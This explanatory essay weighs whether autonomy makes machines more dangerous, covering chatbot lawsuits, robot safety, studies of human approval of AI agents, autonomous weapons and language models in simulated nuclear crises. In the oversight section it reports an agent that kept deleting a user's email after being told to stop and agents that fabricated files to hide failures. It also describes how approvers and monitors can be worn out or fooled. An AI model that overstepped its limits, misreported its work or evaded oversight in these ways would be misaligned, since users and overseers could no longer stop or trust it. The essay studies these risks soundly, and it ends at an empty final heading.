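The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, allege that ChatGPT reinforced troubling ideas about life and death. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that, according to the family, police identified his conversations with AI as a contributing factor. If accurate, this gives the allegation some support, but it is the family's account of a police conclusion, not a court's finding.

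Other lawsuits concern violence against other people. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes several:

- One suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in Connecticut in August 2025.
- Another alleges that ChatGPT enabled a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that left two people dead, and failed to recognise the threat in the accused gunman's messages.
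- James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence, so no court has established that there was a plot, let alone that a chatbot helped with it.

These suits make different accusations. Encouraging an attack is worse than failing to recognise one, and differs from recognising a threat and not reporting it. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) covers a dispute over a duty to report. OpenAI argues that the law should not hold it to the standard for psychotherapists, who must warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats.

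The legal questions are mostly unresolved. Character.AI, another chatbot company, and its partner Google settled suits over the suicides of two younger teenagers without admitting liability, according to The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate*. The settlements don't establish what caused the deaths. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight US state attorneys general filed their own suits in October 2026, accusing OpenAI of various illegal activities. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, it was still unclear on 1 December whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

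If the allegations are right, the fault is probably a misspecified objective. The Raines' lawyer says ChatGPT "relentlessly validated" everything Adam wrote. A model trained to give replies that users like could easily learn to agree with them. This is mostly harmless, but it could be disastrous with someone in crisis. The model also bases each reply on the conversation so far, so one bad exchange can make the next one worse.

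Autonomy has little to do with this. A chatbot that only returns text ranks lowest on the autonomy scale that Mitchell and colleagues propose, and the user can stop at any time. But the only person who can interrupt the conversation may be the one who most needs help. Taking away the chatbot's tools would not change that, but ending dangerous conversations or alerting another person might.

### What autonomy changes

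Autonomy lets a machine act faster and more often, and it can also let more errors build up before anyone checks the machine's work. If each step of a task has a 1% chance of a dangerous mistake and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is about 10% over 10 steps and 63% over 100. In practice the steps often aren't independent, because a machine builds on its earlier mistakes. A person who reviews the work every 10 steps can stop this buildup, but only if the machine works slowly enough and the reviewer is paying attention.

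| Fault | Does it need autonomy? | What autonomy changes | Is the result violence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception error or unfamiliar conditions | No: an automatic door can misread its sensor | A wrong reading leads straight to an action, with less chance that a person spots it | No, an accident |
| Misspecified objective | Partly: the machine must have some choice of how to score well, though a person could carry out its bad advice | More attempts at finding loopholes, and longer chains of unapproved steps | Possibly, if force is a means to the goal |
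| Goal misgeneralisation | Partly, for the same reason | The machine can pursue the wrong goal for longer before anyone notices | Usually an accident, but violence if the wrong goal calls for force |
| Poor handover | Partly: a machine must be in control first, but simple automation is enough | The person has less to do, so attention fades, and the machine's speed leaves less time to react | No, an accident |
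| Hijacking | No: attackers can take over remote-controlled machines | One break-in can lead to many fast actions, with no operator to notice | Yes, by the attacker, if they intend to use force |
| Misuse | No: people can misuse any tool | One person can do more, without helpers who might refuse | Yes, by the user, if they intend to use force |
| Harmful conversation | No: the chatbot only writes text | Little, although replies are instant and nobody else checks them first | Suicide and murder are violence, but a person commits them |

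Autonomy can also prevent accidents, since an automatic brake reacts faster than any driver.

### Why general-purpose robots are harder to bound

A traditional factory arm is fairly easy to make safe because engineers can work out everywhere it can reach and fence off that space. The fence protects people outside it even if the program is wrong. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) notes that industrial standards also require force limits, speed monitoring and reliable emergency stops. These measures still fail when someone enters the fenced area with the power on, as many of the factory deaths show, but they don't depend on the robot understanding anything.

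Many newer robots run on foundation models, the large, broadly trained AI models behind chatbots. If someone asks such a robot to clean up a spill, it interprets the room and plans its actions on the spot. It can't work inside a safety cage, because it shares space with the people it serves and some tasks require touching them.

Dangers in the home are also harder to define. Sinha and colleagues explain that traditional robot safety means avoiding a set of unsafe physical states, such as an arm moving fast close to a person. In a home, safety often depends on what the objects are and who is present. A robot should not serve peanuts to someone with an allergy, leave a blanket on a heater or clean the kitchen with a mixture of bleach and ammonia. Nobody can list every hazard in advance. Barez gives the example of pouring from a kettle, which takes the same movement whether the boiling water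 lands in a mug or on a child's hand.

Barez also argues that self-driving cars are a poor guide to regulating household robots, because roads have maps, markings and traffic laws, while kitchens have no equivalent. Waymo's good safety record is therefore only weak evidence about how a household robot would perform.

Kim and colleagues argue that training a model to behave safely improves its typical behaviour but leaves nothing to stop the robot when the model gets something wrong. They propose adding separate layers outside the model, one to screen its plans and another to enforce physical limits on the robot's movements. They argue that both are necessary because a filter on movements can't detect when handing someone a knife is dangerous, while a model that can assess that danger may be too slow to prevent a collision. Barez similarly recommends zones around people that a robot's arms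 cannot enter, and a physical emergency brake.

Physical limits on a robot's speed and force seem especially valuable because they cap the severity of a collision whatever the model does, even if someone has hijacked it. They would also restrain a robot that had developed its own reasons to resist people, as the instrumental convergence thesis suggests it might. But a slow, gentle robot can still leave a towel on a hot stove. Preventing that takes judgement, which a remote human operator would normally supply. Removing the operator is therefore riskier in a kitchen than behind a factory fence, at least until the robot's judgement is as good as the operator's.

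## Does removing human approval make a machine more dangerous?

Removing human approval usually makes a machine more dangerous if nothing else changes. A person who must approve each action will block some of the dangerous ones, though the share blocked varies widely. Developers rarely remove approval without changing something else, because they tend to remove it when the machine has improved or when they want it to do much more. The evidence comes from road tests and experiments with people overseeing AI agents, and almost all of it concerns mistakes rather than violence.

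### The case for keeping a person in control

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, which write and run their own code and are the top level of their autonomy scale, partly because errors compound. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, its user may notice. If the same model chooses which tool to run, its mistake becomes a wrong action, and if it also decides what to do next, its later steps build on that mistake. Actions that are safe one at a time can also combine into something harmful that nobody thought to forbid.

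An agent's actions can also exceed the limits people set. An agent that creates new code can keep producing actions that its developers did not foresee and so wrote no safeguards against, possibly including actions that override existing safeguards. An agent that uses the same screens and accounts as its user could delete files or spend money without setting off any warning.

One example in the paper is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found no attack. A machine with authority to retaliate without human approval might have started a nuclear war.

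Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about AI agents from industry surveys, case studies, product descriptions and news articles. They sorted the claimed benefits and harms under 14 values, such as safety, privacy and efficiency, then reasoned about how each of their levels of autonomy would affect each value. They concluded that risks to safety, security and privacy rise with autonomy, while for efficiency and several other values both the benefits and the risks can grow. Their reasoning may well be right, but they did not count incidents or compare injury rates, so it can't show how large the effect is or whether a machine's greater competence would outweigh it.

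*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) identifies four traits that make a system more agentic: its designers specify less about how it should reach a goal, it affects the world more directly, it acts more as if it were pursuing a measurable objective, and it plans further ahead. Removing human approval changes only how directly the system affects the world. A factory robot can work for long periods without an operator, but Chan and colleagues do not count it as agentic because it stays in the factory and affects only the product it is making.

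The harms that Chan and colleagues anticipate are mostly slow and widespread, such as people losing collective control over important decisions. One of their examples is a rent-setting algorithm that may have helped push up rents across the United States. Human approval would do little to prevent this sort of harm, since someone checking one rent at a time would see nothing alarming. Their warnings are predictions, and they call for ways to measure agency so that researchers can study when it causes harm.

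*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses a different definition, in which fully autonomous AI sets its own objectives and has no responsible person overseeing it. The paper gives 12 arguments against building such AI, ranging from human extinction to job losses. The closest it comes to measuring the danger is a chart of AI incidents reported in the media, which stayed below 100 for about seven years and then rose above 600 from February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT launched. But the chart covers all AI, and ChatGPT at the time mostly wrote text. Many more people were using AI and many more journalists were writing about it, so reported incidents would probably have risen even if no system had gained any autonomy.

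One of their arguments counts against human oversight, the remedy they propose. They warn that people accept AI systems' decisions without checking them. If so, many of those people would make poor overseers.

### Limits without an approver, and machines that make fewer mistakes

A machine can act without human approval and still have very little ability to do harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as one option for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The sandbox isolates the agent's tools so that they cannot take dangerous actions, even if nobody checks each command, but someone has to configure it for every new capability.

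Developers can also restrict an agent to tasks its user would be able and entitled to perform, as Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) note in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*. This still allows the agent to do things the user would regret, such as emptying the user's bank account, because people are entitled to do those things themselves.

Mitchell and colleagues accept that limits can work. They say that at the first four of their five levels of autonomy, developers control what code an agent can use and can build in protections, such as blocking contact with outsiders. Their objection is strongest against agents that write new code, which might get around software limits, and weaker against physical limits on a robot's speed and force.

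Another reply is that removing a person from the process also removes that person's mistakes. Waymo's injury record on city streets is the best evidence for this. Waiting for a human can also be dangerous, as it was in Tempe, where Uber's software delayed braking for one second, partly to give the operator time to take over.

These replies show that removing approval doesn't necessarily make a machine dangerous overall, but approval may still be useful. Its value depends largely on how many dangerous actions people stop, which researchers can measure.

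### What Waymo's test drivers prevented

The ideal experiment would keep the car, the software and the road the same and remove only the human operator. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) comes fairly close. In 2019 Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, with a trained operator in the driver's seat. Whenever an operator took over, the company simulated what its software would have done if the operator had not, and how other road users would have responded.

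The paper combines these miles with 65,000 driverless ones. It reports 20 actual contacts with other vehicles or people, and 27 more that would have happened in simulation if the operator had not taken over. One of these 47 contacts involved a car with no operator, so operators prevented 27 of the other 46, or 59%. They also seem to have made 2 of the 20 actual contacts less severe.

"Crash" is also too strong a word for many of these events. Waymo expected no injury in 30 of the 47, and the paper counts even a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car. The operators appear to have done better when the risk of injury was higher. When an operator was in the car, they prevented or softened 13 of the 16 contacts that had a meaningful chance of causing injury. In one case, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo's lane late at night, and the operator took over. In a simulation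 without the takeover, the software stopped the Waymo in its lane and the other car hit it at 29 mph.

Most of the contacts that the operators failed to prevent were probably beyond their control. In at least 13 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, usually at low speed and often while the Waymo was stopped.

The figures depend on Waymo's simulations, which could be wrong in either direction, because some drivers might have swerved in time and others might have been looking at their phones. Waymo also chose operators with good driving records, trained them in defensive driving and monitored them for drowsiness, so Schwall and colleagues expect them to avoid collisions better than people in an ordinary driving role. These operators supervised the car and did not approve each manoeuvre, so the result shows what alert supervisors can do under good conditions. Uber's operator in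 Tempe was distracted and supervised the car under much worse conditions.

### Why people miss dangerous actions

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and has less idea of what is going on. The operator's remaining task is to step in when the machine fails, which is when practice and awareness matter most.

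In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They describe several ways this can happen. People accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong (automation bias), and seeing the suggestion first makes it harder to form an independent view. Their attention fades, as the operator's did in Tempe. Their skills also fade, and someone who learns a job with an agent's help may never acquire them.

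When an agent stops every few moments to ask permission, its user learns to click "yes" because "yes" is nearly always the right answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both identified this approval fatigue as a core vulnerability when the US government consulted them. It also cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear approvers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

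Training could make the problem worse. If developers treat users' approvals as evidence of success, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, an agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe this as a potential feedback loop but do not measure how often it occurs.

Mitchell and Ghosh argued in a 2025 paper that people should keep control of AI agents, and they now argue in another that people are bad at overseeing them. The two papers are compatible because giving up control may be risky, and a person who clicks "approve" may have already given up control.

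Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. Anthropic has gone further with Claude Code, where an automated check now replaces most approval prompts by default on several plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says research suggests that this is safer than how a typical user handles the prompts. Anthropic has an interest in an agent that interrupts its customers less. It also compares the check with people who click through prompts, so the comparison doesn't show that the check is safer than a careful reviewer.

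### Experiments with people overseeing AI agents

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) directly tested human approval by having people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the task called for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

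The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked, on average, 59.6% of the 7 unrequested actions and allowed 94% of the necessary ones. Thirty of them let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was fairly harmless, and excluding that action raises the share blocked to 68%. They most often blocked a public post announcing that the user was travelling, which only 7 of them allowed.

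Showing people fewer prompts did not make them more careful. In another group, an AI model cleared 8 of the necessary actions, leaving 10 prompts that included all 7 unrequested actions, and people blocked 53.9% of the unrequested ones. A third group wrote its own rules in advance for actions such as spending money or deleting files, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up, so about 40% were blocked overall.

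This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to reduce approval fatigue by cutting the number of prompts. But people who approved all 18 actions spent about 8 seconds on each, or less than two and a half minutes in total. That is probably too short for much fatigue to set in, so fewer prompts might still help someone who sees hundreds a day.

Approvers do worse when a mistake is hidden. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects (39%), though they had little trouble noticing defects that made the checks fail. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a hidden defect, they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5.

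Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only 6 beginners and 7 advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair itself, so we can't tell from this difference how much longer checking would help.

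People may pay closer attention after seeing an agent fail, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had ended in an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when one trouble-free task came in between. These counts are small and come from very few people. More encouragingly, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half of the experiment to 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their earlier code performed. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

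Better displays may not solve this problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 people use a web-browsing agent. One participant, who was ordering a pizza with extras, read in the agent's log that it had put three items in the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart held only two.

The researchers then designed a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with another 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. A sample of 12 is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but a display that makes people more confident without making them more accurate could do harm.

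*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research in this area is theoretical or based on artificial checking tasks. As a result, problems are far more common in the experiments than they would be in a reasonably safe machine.

| People checking | What they had to catch | How common it was | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's trained operators | Contact with another road user | About 1 in 130,000 miles | 59% |
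| Yan's participants, approving every action | Unrequested actions | 7 in 18 actions | 60% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers | Hidden defects in code | 1 in 3 tasks | 39% |

People tend to be worse at spotting things they rarely see, so the two laboratory figures may overstate how well real approvers do. Waymo's operators show that people can still catch rare problems. But a car heading straight for the operators was much easier to notice than a subtle defect in code, and Waymo worked hard to keep them alert.

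### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how these effects combine. It applies the earlier formula for expected harm and treats every harmful act as equally severe. Suppose a machine takes a million actions, 10 of which are dangerous, and a human approver catches 6 of those, leaving 4. A better machine takes only 3 dangerous actions in a million.

| Machine | Actions | Dangerous actions | Share caught | Harmful acts |
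|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with approval | 1 million | 10 | 60% | 4 |
| Original, without approval | 1 million | 10 | None | 10 |
| Better, without approval | 1 million | 3 | None | 3 |
| Better, without approval, used ten times as much | 10 million | 30 | None | 30 |
| Better, with approval | 1 million | 3 | 60% | 1.2 |

Removing human approval from the original machine raises harmful acts from 4 to 10. The machine, its tasks and its amount of use stay the same, so the whole increase comes from removing approval.

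Replacing the original machine and its approver with the better machine acting without approval lowers the average number of harmful acts from 4 to 3. This is the relevant comparison for someone choosing between the two arrangements, but it changes both the machine's competence and whether a person approves its actions, so it doesn't show that removing approval was safe. The better machine would cause only 1.2 harmful acts on average if someone still approved its actions and caught the same share of the dangerous ones.

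The rise from 3 to 30 comes entirely from using the better machine more, since each action is as dangerous as before. Whether autonomy is to blame depends on why the machine was used more. If nobody could have approved ten million actions, removing approval made the growth possible, and the extra harm is part of the effect of removing it. But the machine may have taken over work that would have happened anyway. Ten million approved actions by the original machine would have caused 40 harmful acts, so 30 would be an improvement. The better machine would cause fewer than the original 4 harmful acts over ten million actions only if its rate fell below 0.4 per million.

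The 60% catch rate is the least certain number in the example. At 8 seconds each, a million approvals would take about 2,200 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. The approver would see one dangerous action in every 100,000 and would be right to approve all the others. Hardly anyone could stay alert through that. If the catch rate fell to 10%, approval would reduce the harmful acts only from 10 to 9.

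Microsoft's proposal looks much better in these terms. Suppose software picked out the 1,000 riskiest actions, including all 10 dangerous ones. An approver could spend five minutes on each and finish in about 83 hours, and 1 in 100 would be dangerous, which is often enough to make checking worthwhile. Picking the right 1,000 is difficult, and any dangerous action the software misses goes ahead unchecked.

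### When approval helps

Approval reduces harm when the person has enough time, information, competence and power to stop a dangerous action.

A person has no time to approve actions that happen in a fraction of a second, such as a robot's balance corrections or emergency braking. A person can still approve the task beforehand, and physical limits can protect people while the machine carries it out. Approval is more useful for actions that can wait and can't be undone, such as deleting a company's backups.

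A human approver must have information from a source other than the machine's own account of what it is doing. In 1980, people recognized that a missile alarm was false by comparing separate warning systems. The participant who trusted the pizza log had the real cart open in the browser but relied on the agent's description.

A competent overseer knows the work well enough to recognise a bad action, as the advanced programmers more often did. Someone who has delegated the work for years may have lost that knowledge. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend that overseers regularly do the job without AI and write down their own view before seeing the agent's.

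An approver's power to refuse an action depends partly on the software. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her inbox and carried on when she told it to stop. Nothing in the software made the agent wait for her answer. An approver's power also depends on their employer. A person with a target for how many actions to clear each hour has a reason to say yes, and so does one who profits from the result.

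Apart from the defects researchers planted, all of this evidence concerns machines that were not trying to get past the approver. An agent that meant to hurt someone would have reason to make its actions look routine. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research in which agents hid their failures by fabricating files or giving unsupported results, and they warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could hide harmful behaviour. People might therefore catch a smaller share of deliberate harm than of mistakes.

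Organisations can test their approvers by planting known errors among an agent's actions, with safeguards so that none can take effect, and counting how many the approver stops. An approver who stops only 10 in 100 adds very little safety, and the organisation would do better to restrict what the machine can reach.

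## Does autonomy in weapons lead to more killing?

People build weapons for violence, so an autonomous weapon doesn't need hostile aims of its own to be dangerous. Autonomy can change how many people die by affecting how often a weapon hits the wrong people, how many attacks one person can launch, and perhaps how willing leaders are to go to war. Machines might eventually make fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers, but they can repeat a mistake much faster. No army publishes enough data to show which effect is larger.

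### How a weapon selects a target

The users of an autonomous weapon decide in advance what counts as a target, and where and for how long the weapon may search. Its sensors scan the area, and its software compares what they detect with a stored description, such as the signal of an enemy radar or the heat and outline of a tank. If the match is close enough, the weapon attacks without further human action. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the operator may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. With a remotely operated drone, by contrast, a person can choose the target and decide when to fire.

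Defensive systems, such as the radar-guided guns that protect warships from missiles, have had automatic modes for decades. They fire at fast objects coming towards the ship, and the crew can switch them off. A loitering munition has more freedom, because it circles over an area looking for something to attack. Some models send video to an operator, who picks the target. Others, such as Israel's Harpy, search for radar transmitters and dive at one without asking anybody. (The Kargu-2 in Libya was a loitering munition, though nobody has established that it chose its own targets there.)

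A drone with automatic final guidance has much less freedom. Its pilot picks a vehicle on a screen, and software steers the drone for the last part of the flight, so it can still hit the vehicle if the enemy jams the radio link. But if a civilian car pulls up alongside after the link fails, the pilot can't call off the attack.

Where a weapon is used probably matters as much as its type. A munition that searches for armed people in a town could confuse any of thousands of civilians with its targets, a risk that is much smaller for a ship's gun that searches for missiles over open sea, where there are few civilians.

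### Could machines obey the laws of war better than soldiers?

The laws of war require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm that is disproportionate to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots could eventually follow these rules better than people do. A soldier who can't tell whether a figure in a doorway is armed may shoot first to stay alive. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it could wait. It would feel no anger after losing a comrade, and it could combine information from many sensors before firing. It could also report crimes by the soldiers around it.

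Arkin judges autonomous weapons against how soldiers actually behave, and he cites a 2006 survey of US troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and Marines said they had mistreated civilians, which included hitting or kicking people and needlessly damaging property. About 17% agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. 55% of soldiers and 40% of Marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Angry troops were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians.

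The survey shows a lot of room for improvement, but not that a machine would do better. Arkin was forecasting, and he acknowledged "daunting problems", including how to translate the laws of war into rules a machine can use and how to tell civilians from combatants.

His article also contains evidence for the opposite conclusion. He cites a famous claim that only 15% of American soldiers interviewed after Second World War battles had fired at the enemy, and a study in which half of the pilots of one type of fighter in Korea never fired their guns. Historians have questioned the first figure. But if many people are reluctant to kill, that reluctance saves lives, and a machine without fear or anger would presumably lack it too and fire every time its rules allowed.

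Critics make three main objections. The first is that machines can't reliably identify civilians. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, argues that no sensor can detect whether someone is a civilian, because this depends on what the person is doing and why, and many fighters wear no uniform. *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch, gives the example of a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A person could recognise what was happening, but a machine might detect only two weapons and an adult charging. Computer vision has improved a lot since then, and frightened soldiers make this mistake too. But judging intentions is harder than recognising objects, especially when the enemy is trying to deceive the machine.

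Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, warns that autonomous weapons could erode accountability for violations of the law. If such a weapon unlawfully kills a family, the commander may not have foreseen it, the programmer may not have intended it, and no court can punish the weapon. Commanders would then have less fear of punishment for using such weapons carelessly, which could lead to more deaths. The accountability gap seems narrower when recklessness is obvious, since a court could still convict a commander who launched a weapon into a town knowing that it couldn't distinguish civilians from combatants.

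The philosopher Peter Asaro objects to autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity. He argues that nobody should be killed unless a person who can understand the value of a life has considered whether to take it. This objection would still apply if machines killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, so it isn't evidence about whether autonomy leads to more killing. It also seems to apply to some older weapons, because an artillery crew shelling a distant position rarely considers each person there.

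The disagreement between Arkin and his critics about civilian deaths is partly empirical, but nobody can currently resolve it. That would require data like Waymo's crash data, showing how many attacks autonomous and human-controlled weapons made in similar conditions and how many civilians each killed.

### When every weapon has the same flaw

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official now at the Center for a New American Security, argues that a faulty autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition or someone manages to stop it. Every other weapon with the same software could do the same, a risk that average error rates don't capture.

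If 1,000 soldiers each independently have a 1% chance of attacking civilians by mistake, there will be about 10 mistaken attacks. Suppose instead that 1,000 drones share a flaw that makes them mistake a local type of bus for a troop carrier, and there is a 1% chance that the enemy's territory has such buses. The average is still 10 mistaken attacks, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 1,000. The drones could therefore have a perfect record until they were used somewhere with such buses, where they would all make the same mistake.

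If a person had to approve each attack, someone would probably notice the problem after the first few. Limits on how long a weapon may search, how far it may travel and how many targets it may attack would also contain the damage, even if the enemy had jammed the signal to call it back.

Faults could also spread between opposing forces. *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a 2026 magazine-style feature, recounts Scharre's comparison with the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 9% of its value within minutes. He fears a "flash war" in which each side's weapons respond to the other's before anyone understands what is happening. Share prices recovered in less than an hour, but deaths in a flash war would be irreversible. Two enemies also have no authority above them that can halt the fighting the way a stock exchange can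 suspend trading.

### Who decided to fire in three mistaken shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In 1988, the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf. These incidents are less clear-cut than people suggest when they cite the Patriot cases as a warning against automation and the Vincennes as a warning against relying on humans.

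| Aircraft | What the system indicated | Who or what decided to fire | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Tornado, 23 March 2003 | Wrongly, that the jet was a missile | The Patriot's crew, with about a minute to decide | 2 |
| US Navy F/A-18, 2 April 2003 | Wrongly, that a ballistic missile was approaching | The Patriot's software, in automatic mode | 1 |
| Iran Air Flight 655, 3 July 1988 | Correctly, that the airliner was climbing | The ship's captain, after his crew reported that it was descending | 290 |

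The Tornado's flight path resembled that of a missile that homes in on radars, and the signal that should have identified it as friendly was not working. Britain's inquiry found that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and that the software would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited. The crew's approval was a weak safeguard because they had little time and no good independent source of information, and they were working in conditions that encourage automation bias.

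Autonomy had a more direct role in the F/A-18 case. In Scharre's account, an officer ordered the battery to ready its launchers as a precaution. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. If it had needed a separate order to fire, someone would have had another chance to question the false track, though they might well have believed it.

Arkin cites the Vincennes as a possible case of "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress accept information that fits what they expect and overlook the rest. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew expected an air attack. A machine that fired only at aircraft descending towards the ship might not have shot down the airliner, but one programmed to fire at any unidentified aircraft that did not respond to warnings could have killed the same 290 people. The ship's system also added to the confusion,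 because its large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

Together, the cases support the earlier point that human approval needs time and independent information. They can't show whether people or machines make this kind of mistake more often.

### Would autonomous weapons make war more likely?

Even a weapon that never hit the wrong target could lead to more deaths if it made leaders more willing to fight. An article in The Forge, an Australian military publication, calls this a moral hazard because leaders may act more aggressively when fewer of their own people are at risk. It also warns that an enemy could mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack.

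*Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation from the American research organisation RAND, used game theory to model a confrontation between major powers over a third country. It found that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the chance of winning, lowering the economic cost or increasing the political benefits of fighting, though none of these effects is guaranteed. It also found that robotic weapons made no significant difference to Russian public support for a hypothetical intervention, which is some evidence against the idea that voters will back a war because machines are fighting it.

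Researchers have also studied escalation with wargames, in which players make decisions in an invented crisis. In the game behind RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), players could choose how much autonomy to give their forces' systems. They used the settings to signal resolve, a bit like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to escalation that the players had not intended. The game is relevant because players could vary autonomy, but a single exploratory game can't show how often such escalation would happen.

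A more recent game at Stanford University's Hoover Institution suggests that people are reluctant to give up control. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* describes a session in which American policy staff played Chinese military leaders in a standoff over Taiwan. They could let an AI system fire on its own to defend their ships, but every group kept requiring human approval, however dangerous the crisis became. The system still malfunctioned and killed American soldiers, but the designers had scripted this in advance, so it isn't evidence that a real system would fail. The players might also have chosen differently if real missiles had been approaching.

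### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

Other researchers have replaced the human players with language models. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential early experiment. In each simulation, copies of one model governed eight invented nations for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade deals to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models 10 times in each of three scenarios.

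Of the four models with safety training, GPT-4 and Claude 2 never chose a nuclear action, and the other two did so at most 0.21% of the time. A version of GPT-4 without that training chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time, and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it." These models are long out of date, but the gap between the two versions of GPT-4 suggests that safety training greatly affects how often a model chooses nuclear actions.

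Newer models have not been reliably more peaceful. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

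Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes, in 95% of the games. This figure may include some games in which a player only made threats, because the scale ranks a threat of all-out attack above a limited strike. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring only three times. In two of those cases, the model had chosen a less extreme action, and a rule simulating accidents escalated it.

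GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. A safety test without a deadline could therefore have made the model look much more restrained than it was.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on single decisions instead of whole games. It collected about 380,000 answers across 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8% and 23% of the time. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

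These figures look far lower than Payne's, but small risks add up over a long game. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two players made about 31 decisions between them. If each decision had an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of games would include it. Differences in the models, the scenarios or how the players react to each other could explain the rest of the gap.

The models were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. A commander would find it hard to rely on an adviser like that, even one that was peaceful on average.

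### What the simulations can't show

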